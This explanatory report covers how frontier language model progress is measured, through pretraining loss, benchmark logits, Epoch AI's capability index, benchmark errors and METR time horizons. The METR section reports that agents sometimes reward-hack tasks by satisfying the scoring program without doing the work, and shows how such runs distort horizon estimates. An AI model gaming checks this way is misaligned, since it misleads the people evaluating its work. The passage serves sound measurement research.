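# How fast frontier language models are improving, and how far the gains carry over to systems built on them

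## What does it mean to say that language models are improving, and that the improvement carries over?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce sentences, computer code or commands for other programs. ChatGPT, Claude, coding assistants and some robot controllers run on such models. A *frontier model* is one that was among the most capable when it was released.

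At the start of December 2026, the frontier models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, all released between 9 and 18 November according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Fable 5.2 first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with a score of 65. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it leads only at its maximum effort setting and ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. Anthropic also has an unreleased November model that scores well above Fable 5.2 on the company's own measure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

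When people say that language models are improving, they usually mean the trained models. Most people use products that companies build from these models, and a product may not improve at the same rate as the model it uses. Comparing the two requires knowing which stages of building a system can produce gains, and what units to measure those gains in.

### From pretraining to a product

Development starts with *pretraining*. The developer feeds trillions of tokens of text to a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. After each batch, a training program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the network assigns to the tokens that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the score is the negative natural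 logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 0.4 gives a score of 0.92, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The average score over all tokens is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

The result is a *base model*, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because questions often appear in lists.

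More compute, better text or a better network design can all improve a model at this stage, and the improvement shows up as a lower loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI measured them on a sample of its own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The differences look tiny, with GPT-4o at about 0.904 and the larger GPT-4.5 at 0.876. This means the average probability given to the correct token (a geometric mean) rose from 40.5% to 41.6%. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to a task anyone cares about (quoted in Mint's *Explained*).

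*Post-training* covers all the training after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further on example replies, so it answers questions instead of extending them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The grader can be a simple check, such as whether code passes its tests. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it.

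A gain at this stage can be large and leave no trace in the pretraining loss, which, as Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that merges many tests into one number. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

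| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best base model of the four but comes third. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers from OpenAI's curve that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining contributed again from GPT-5.3 on. That may be slightly too strong, because the held-out sample is small and a sample of code could miss pretraining gains in other subjects.

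The table also mixes the effects of training with the effects of computation spent on each question. Models such as o1 and o3 were trained differently, and they also use more computation per question because they write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to sharper intuition and extra run-time computation to slower, more methodical thought. Users can often adjust a trained model's run-time computation, which is why Fable 5.2 has more than one index score.

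The last component is the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command, the harness executes it and appends the result to the text, and this repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. Better tool descriptions or a better memory can raise the success rate without any change to the model's parameters, so it is hard to tell how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the harness. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a working operating system. This required both a capable model and software that could keep that many agents running, and a single demonstration cannot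 show how much each contributed.

One trained model can sit inside several products. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same *underlying model* and differ in their safeguards.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For pretraining, a standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the network computes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, or another 4.

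Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 50,000 chips would need about 35 days. Real frontier runs are of roughly this order of magnitude or smaller. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, many of them far less.

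The rule should count only the parameters a model activates for each token, which in many current models are a fraction of the total. Compute used for reinforcement learning has to be added separately. Compute is also an input rather than a measure of ability, so two developers can use the same 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and produce models of quite different ability.

### Why a raw benchmark score is a poor ruler

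A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) traces the scores on one benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from astronomy to international law. Random guessing scores 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. MMLU had reached *saturation*, meaning the best models scored so close to the maximum, and to each other, that the test no longer distinguished them.

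This pattern is typical. Most tests have a few easy questions, a few very hard ones and many of medium difficulty. The score barely rises while models are weak, climbs quickly as they become able to answer the medium questions, and slows again when only the hardest remain. Plotted against ability, the score forms an S-shaped curve, so a gain of one percentage point reflects a larger improvement in ability near the ends of the curve than in the middle.

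The usual correction is to convert the success rate p to its *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Score | Logit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 95% | 2.94 |

In log-odds, going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, while going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, nearly twice as much progress for half as many percentage points. The second step also removes a larger share of failures, half rather than a fifth.

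The logit transform straightens an S-shaped curve only if the curve is logistic and a score of 100% is attainable, which it isn't on MMLU. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, a gain of 0.37 logits if the ceiling is 100%. If the ceiling is 93.5%, the odds rise from 86.4:7.1 to 90.2:3.3, and the gain is 0.81 logits. An estimate of progress on a nearly saturated test can therefore double when the test's assumed error rate changes, so it deserves little weight.

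Moving to a harder test does not solve the problem, because scores on the new test can't be compared with scores on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* makes this complaint about AI benchmarks in general, and Lee's figures illustrate it. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 led Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of the same kind, with 44.7%. The scores are almost the same even though Gemini 3.1 is far more capable than GPT-3.

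### Doubling times and index points

Two common ways to put progress on a longer scale are to measure a quantity that can keep growing, such as the length of task a model can complete (its *time horizon*), and to combine many benchmarks into an index like the ECI. The two methods give rates of progress in different units.

People describe exponential growth with either a doubling time or a yearly factor. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, so a doubling time of 3.6 months means growth by a factor of about 10 a year, 4 months means a factor of 8, and 7 months means a factor of about 3.3. Conversely, T = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor), so fourfold growth a year means doubling every 6 months. Modest differences in doubling time compound quickly. After two years, a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months has grown by a factor of about 100, while one that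 doubles every 7 months has grown by a factor of about 11.

Index points can't be converted into percentage gains or doubling times, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is for degrees Celsius. The research group Epoch AI builds its index, the ECI, from 41 benchmarks. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score is 2.5% higher than Sol's, but that doesn't mean Astra is 2.5% more capable. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the order and the gaps unchanged but turn the 2.5% into 6.5%. A rate of 15 points a year means that the frontier score rises by 15 points each year, not by 15%, and it doesn't imply a doubling time.

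An index also averages over fields. GPT-6 Astra leads overall but trails in software engineering, where Jaeho Lee gives it 164 against 167 for Fable 5.1. On another test, reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering.

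### Transfer: level and slope

A *downstream system* is anything built on a model, such as a fine-tuned version, an agent with tools, a multimodal system, or a product. *Transfer* is how much a downstream system improves when the model under it improves by a given amount. Transfer is easy to confuse with how good the system is.

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent and an assistant that handles insurance claims, and replaces the old model in both with a new one that scores 10 index points higher, changing nothing else. The numbers are invented.

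| System | Success with old model | Success with new model | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 80% | 82% | 2 | 0.13 |
| Claims assistant | 30% | 50% | 20 | 0.85 |

The coding agent has the higher *level*, before and after, but the claims assistant has the steeper *slope*, gaining 0.085 logits per index point against the coding agent's 0.013. The level is useful for choosing a system to use today, but predicting what next year's model will do for each system requires the slope. Assuming that the better system also benefits more could make that prediction badly wrong.

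But a flat slope can be an artefact of the test. If 15% of the coding tasks are impossible to pass, the agent can score at most 85%, and its gain measured against that ceiling is 0.54 logits, about four times the first estimate.

Actual upgrades are uneven too. In scores reported by Hindustan Times, Fable 5.2 got 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding agents, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. These are gains of 0.59 and 1.58 logits. One shouldn't read too much into the ratio, because the spread of difficulty differs between the two tests, so a logit on one need not equal a logit on the other. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a better model improves everything built on it by the same amount.

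Measuring how fast models improve requires changing the model while keeping the harness, effort setting and budget fixed. Product releases rarely keep all three fixed. Fable 5.2's scores on the Artificial Analysis index differ by 3 points between its two effort settings. Anyone who compared an old model at the lower setting with a new one at the higher setting would mistake that difference for progress.

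A model's level of performance is easier to establish than its improvement over earlier models, and is reported more often. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. This result doesn't establish how much the models improved, because a model can miss the standard and still have come much closer to it than its predecessor. Measuring that improvement would require testing both models on the same tasks.

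## How are many benchmarks combined into one growth rate?

Testing an old and a new model on the same tasks works only if the two are fairly close in ability. New models score near the maximum on old tests, and most models from 2023 would score near zero on new ones. To measure growth over several years, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI builds the ECI on the same idea.

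### The formula

The method assumes that each model has a single number for its capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is the inverse of the logit, so the formula amounts to saying that the logit of a score rises in a straight line with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and the score shoots up once models reach that level. If they range from easy to very hard, α is small and the score climbs slowly.

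The estimated capabilities of frontier models rise roughly linearly over time. The calculation does not assume this trend, because it uses neither release dates nor training compute.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-curve (R² of 0.87 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). The two shapes differ most near the ends, so the estimated gap in capability between a model that scores 90% and one that scores 97% depends partly on which shape is used.

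### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 50% on a hard one, but neither has taken the other's test. A third model has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Assume for simplicity that both slopes are 1. The logits of the third model's scores are about 2 and −2, so it is 2 units above the old model and 2 units below the new one. The new model is therefore 4 units above the old one. It would have scored about 98% on the easy test, which would mostly have shown that the test was too easy for it.

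In practice the slopes are unknown too, and finding them takes at least two shared models. If the two models are 2 logits apart on one test and 1 logit apart on the other, the slope of the first test must be twice that of the second. Real scores are noisy, so the method needs many such overlaps, and Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. That left 1,324 scores, about 19% of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. They then used a least-squares program to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

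Ho and colleagues had to fix two of these numbers by hand, because the formula contains only the product α(C − D). Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does halving all capabilities and difficulties while doubling all slopes. They therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, to 0 and its slope to 1. Using another benchmark as the anchor barely changed the results.

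Epoch AI ran some benchmarks itself, such as FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, with a consistent set-up. It collected the other scores from developers and public leaderboards, which generally didn't use the same harness for every model. If a newer model was run with a better harness, any resulting gain would be counted as an improvement in the model.

### Same difficulty, different slope

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, which tests whether models can write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles.

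| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To find how much capability a given score requires, turn the formula round:

C = D + logit(score) / α.

The logit of 80% is ln 4, or 1.386, and the logit of 20% is −1.386, so going from 20% to 80% is a step of 2.77 logits on any benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty cancels out, so converting this step to points only requires dividing by the slope. This gives 2.77 / 0.08 ≈ 35 points for WeirdML and 2.77 / 0.21 ≈ 13 points for ARC-AGI.

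Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that pace, the step would take about eleven months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, so the same models would seem to improve suddenly on one and slowly on the other. Steep benchmarks distinguish models of similar ability well but saturate quickly, so a long series needs both steep and gradual ones.

### How Epoch AI calculates the index now

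The current ECI keeps the formula but replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit. The fit produces thousands of sets of values for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, rather than a single best set, and sets that explain the scores well appear more often. A model's published ECI is the average of its values across these sets. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values, so given the formula and the data, the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside it.

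The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes the noise is smaller for predictions near 0% or 100%. On a benchmark where scores typically stray 10 percentage points from a prediction of 50%, they would stray about 6 points from a prediction of 90%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of its ability.

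During the fit, Epoch AI sets the scale's zero and unit by making the difficulties sum to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores have no intervals because they are fixed by definition. Every other interval describes a position relative to them.

Uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1 has a value of 149.6, with an interval 2.3 points wide. Claude Fable 5 has 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The first GPT-4, at 126.2, has an interval more than 9 points wide, partly because fewer of today's benchmarks are useful for estimating its value. That edition appears to have estimated its intervals by refitting on resampled data, so the Bayesian intervals may differ somewhat. The newest models share some of this uncertainty. If the real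 gap between the two anchors is smaller than the fitted gap, the values of all models above 150 rise together. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are equal, although a one-point lead is weak evidence either way.

Each new batch of scores also changes old values. In an early edition of Epoch AI's index, o3 scored about 144, nearly 6 points below GPT-5. By September 2026 it scored 147, 3 points below, although the model itself had not changed. Part of the shift occurred because the early edition listed effort settings separately. Still, the estimated progress from o3 to GPT-5 roughly halved, so anyone computing a growth rate should take all values from one edition.

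### From the scale to a rate

Ho and colleagues calculated a growth rate by fitting a straight line through the estimated capabilities of models released from 2023 on that set a new record when they came out. The line rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high effort setting, at 2.65.

These are the paper's units, with WinoGrande set at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 on that scale, so the 20 ECI points between the two anchors correspond to about 0.84 units. A rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore roughly 13 ECI points a year, with a range of 11 to 16.

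The estimated rate hardly depends on any small group of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random part of the set each time, and the median rate was 0.54 units a year. The rate depends more on the starting date. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, it fell to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. They trust the later data more because few early models were tested on enough benchmarks. A real change in the rate over time could also explain the lower estimate, and their search for a change in slope found one in 2024.

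An abstract unit is hard to picture, so they also translated capability into time horizon, at a success rate of 50%. They took the models for which METR, a research group that tests AI agents, had measured a horizon, fitted the conversion on about 60% of them and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. Single benchmarks did worse. Among the 18 with enough data, the median R² was 0.62.

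The text of the paper puts the resulting doubling time at around 5 months, while a footnote calculates about 4. The arithmetic supports the footnote. Over a year C rises by 0.55, so the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55) = exp(2.03), or about 7.6. The 4.58 cancels out. The doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / 2.03 = 4.1 months. The other estimates of the rate give:

| Capability units a year | Growth of horizon in a year | Doubling time |
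|---|---|---|
| 0.42 (with data from before 2023) | 4.7 times | 5.4 months |
| 0.45 (low end) | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| 0.55 (central estimate) | 7.6 times | 4.1 months |
| 0.67 (high end) | 11.8 times | 3.4 months |

The central figure is 4 months, and 5 months is the slow end of the range. The real range is wider, because the table treats the 3.69 as exact, which it isn't. Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the launch of the ECI was about 5 index points per doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, that also gives a doubling time of a little over 4 months.

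This agreement is weaker support than an R² of 0.85 suggests, because capability and time horizon both rose steeply over the same years, and any two quantities that do so will correlate. Epoch AI makes this point about its own comparisons between benchmarks. METR's measurements run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart in time rank the same way on almost any test. A harder check would test whether the index predicts which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon.

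### Is one number enough?

The method assumes that a model that is better at mathematics is also better at coding, reading images and everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true. The further it is from the truth, the less an improvement in one skill is likely to carry over to others.

Some evidence supports combining benchmarks. In Epoch AI's comparisons, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is only a little higher for benchmarks from the same field (0.79) than for benchmarks from different fields (0.68). But the spread of release dates inflates these correlations too.

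A more direct test is to look at the *residuals*, the differences between the scores the formula predicts and the scores models actually got. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions have an average R² of 0.81. But the residuals line up with the company that made the model, which they wouldn't do if they were only noise. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real bugs in Python software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

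Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns in the whole dataset with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variance between models, then repeats the process on the variance that remains. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the benchmarks that mattered most, so it behaves like a measure of general capability. The second was only borderline distinguishable from chance. It had positive weights on benchmarks for computer use and office work, such as OSWorld and The Agent Company, and negative weights on video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

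Half the variance is a large share for one component to explain, but it leaves the other half unexplained. The analysis had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the data look more consistent than they are. Other studies disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found a single general factor with another from the same year that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

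Even if a single dimension accounted perfectly for the benchmark scores, there would be two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but someone building on the model for an unusual purpose would benefit automatically in the deep case and see little of the progress in the contingent case unless a developer had trained for something similar. Epoch AI reads the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

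In August 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI replaced the single capability with four: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (old question-answering tests). Each benchmark gets four weights for how much it draws on each capability, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also included groups of people as test-takers. Most people solve nearly all ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale fits both groups.

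The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did, but its results are fragile. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Even then, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently. No frontier model had a score on the tests that best define the legacy axis, so frontier models' positions on that axis are mostly guesswork.

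A single number is a reasonable summary for comparing language models with one another, though it hides some specialisation, but it is a poor basis for comparing models with people. Its growth rate is an average over skills that may be growing at different speeds, weighted by whichever tests Epoch AI could collect. Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The weighting is also somewhat arbitrary, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any questions. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Because it scales them all to the level of the general index, the indices can show that a model is relatively strong in mathematics, but not that models in general are better at mathematics than at coding.

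### What faulty benchmarks do to the index

FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems, was among the hardest tests in the index. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI repaired 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

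As on MMLU, wrong answers in the key cap the score below 100%, and the formula doesn't account for this. The table uses an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15, on which 30% of the problems have wrong answers in the key. The last column gives the capability the formula would infer from the recorded score, given the true difficulty and slope.

| True capability | Score with a correct key | Recorded score | Inferred capability |
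|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 35% | 145.9 |
| 160 | 82% | 57% | 151.9 |
| 170 | 95% | 67% | 154.6 |

Each model is 10 points above the last, but the first gap appears to be 6 points and the second less than 3, so steady progress looks like a slowdown. The distortion is smaller in the real index because other benchmarks partly correct the estimates, and the fit can assign the faulty test a higher difficulty and a shallower slope than it has. But no combination of difficulty and slope can reproduce a ceiling, so some distortion remains, and it is worst for the strongest models.

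The three models stay in the correct order throughout. This is consistent with the real correction, which raised scores across the board and left the rankings mostly unchanged, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). A reliable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but a growth rate depends on the gaps between models, which can be badly wrong even when the order is correct.

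SWE-bench Verified shows the same problem in coding. Its best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI examined 27.6% of the benchmark, made up of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which would put the ceiling near 83.6%. The six-month gain is 0.35 logits if the ceiling is 100% but 1.25 if it is 83.6%, so the apparent plateau may have been fairly rapid progress towards a limit set by the tests.

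That ceiling isn't firm, because OpenAI also found signs of *contamination*, meaning that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that has seen the original fix can reproduce a detail that the tests require but the problem description omits, and so pass a test that a correct solution written without seeing the fix would fail. Because faulty tests lower scores while contamination raises them, the size of each effect can't be determined from the total score.

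Careful reviewers can miss these faults for a long time. Epoch AI once judged the error rate of SWE-bench Verified to be relatively low, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also significantly upgraded its harness for the test in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which is another reason scores from before and after that date differ. When OpenAI later audited a successor, SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and were more likely than the AI investigators to call a task broken, so automated reviews alone may understate the problem.

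Ho and colleagues tested whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks inflates the capability estimates. They made separate estimates from 9 benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score and 10 that no developer had reported, using only tests from 2024 or later to keep the difficulty similar. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to between two and three months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. A constant bias would raise every model's estimate by the same amount and would not change the growth rate. The rate would be too high only if developers had tuned their newer models to the tests more heavily than their older ones,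 and this comparison does not show whether they did.

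## How fast is the length of task that AI agents can finish growing?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an agent can finish, counted as the time they take a skilled person. An agent (a model running in a harness with tools) has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. METR doesn't count how long the agent itself works, which may be ten minutes or a whole day.

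### Timing people and testing agents

METR introduced the method in March 2025 with a suite of 170 tasks. The suite combined three sets of tasks because, according to Second Thoughts, no existing benchmark had both questions easy enough for GPT-2 and questions hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists the three sets: 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 tasks from the HCAST collection that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and 7 AI research tasks that take at least eight hours.

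*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigns a length to each of the 228 tasks in its later suite. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit a solution and a program that scores it. Typically, about four software engineers attempt the task while being timed, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers succeed, one in 30 minutes and the other in two hours, the task counts as one hour long. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded.

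METR then gives the agent the same instructions and runs it on the tasks repeatedly, and the scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure.

### From success rates to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human time, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. A more capable agent has a higher a. The slope b is the number of logits the agent loses each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. At 80% it is 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.386)/b) minutes.

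In an invented example, two agents are released a year apart. Both have b = 0.7, and a is 4.2 for the older agent and 6.3 for the newer one.

| Human time | Older agent succeeds | Newer agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 80% | 97% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 89% |
| 256 minutes | 20% | 67% |
| 1,024 minutes | 6% | 33% |

The older agent has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The newer agent's 50% horizon is 2^(6.3/0.7) = 2⁹ = 512 minutes, or about eight and a half hours. The 50% horizon therefore doubled three times in twelve months, or once every four months.

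With real models, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fits a straight line through the models that were at the frontier when they came out. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption, because the horizon estimates, like those of the ECI, don't use release dates.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, a difference of 3.4 doublings. This implies a slope b of about 0.41, which means that each doubling of task length reduces the model's odds of success by a third.

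The Decoder adds that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as older models', which makes it look as if Opus 4.5 had improved only on long tasks. This conclusion depends on giving each model its own slope, as METR's original method does. If all models share one slope, a model with a longer 50% horizon always has a longer 80% horizon, and both horizons have the same doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian found that the shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. Some of the apparent stagnation at 80% may therefore be noise in the slopes.

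A shallow slope also makes the horizon sensitive to how METR scores doubtful runs. Agents sometimes "reward-hack" a task, satisfying the scoring program without doing what the task asks. Suppose that out of 100 runs on tasks of one length, an agent completes the task as intended in 40, cheats in 10 and fails in 50. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 44% if METR discards those runs. If the logit shifts by the same amount at every length and b is 0.41, a horizon of four hours with cheating counted as success becomes two hours with cheating counted as failure, and about 2 hours and 45 minutes with those runs discarded.

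### The doubling times up to January 2026

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring programs had errors or agents could easily reward-hack the tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, including these:

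| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Interval for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the values in the last rows are probably somewhat too high. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32), which is small compared with the intervals.

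The fitted doubling time depends on the suite, but even more on the year in which the line starts:

| Line starts in | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in a year under 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

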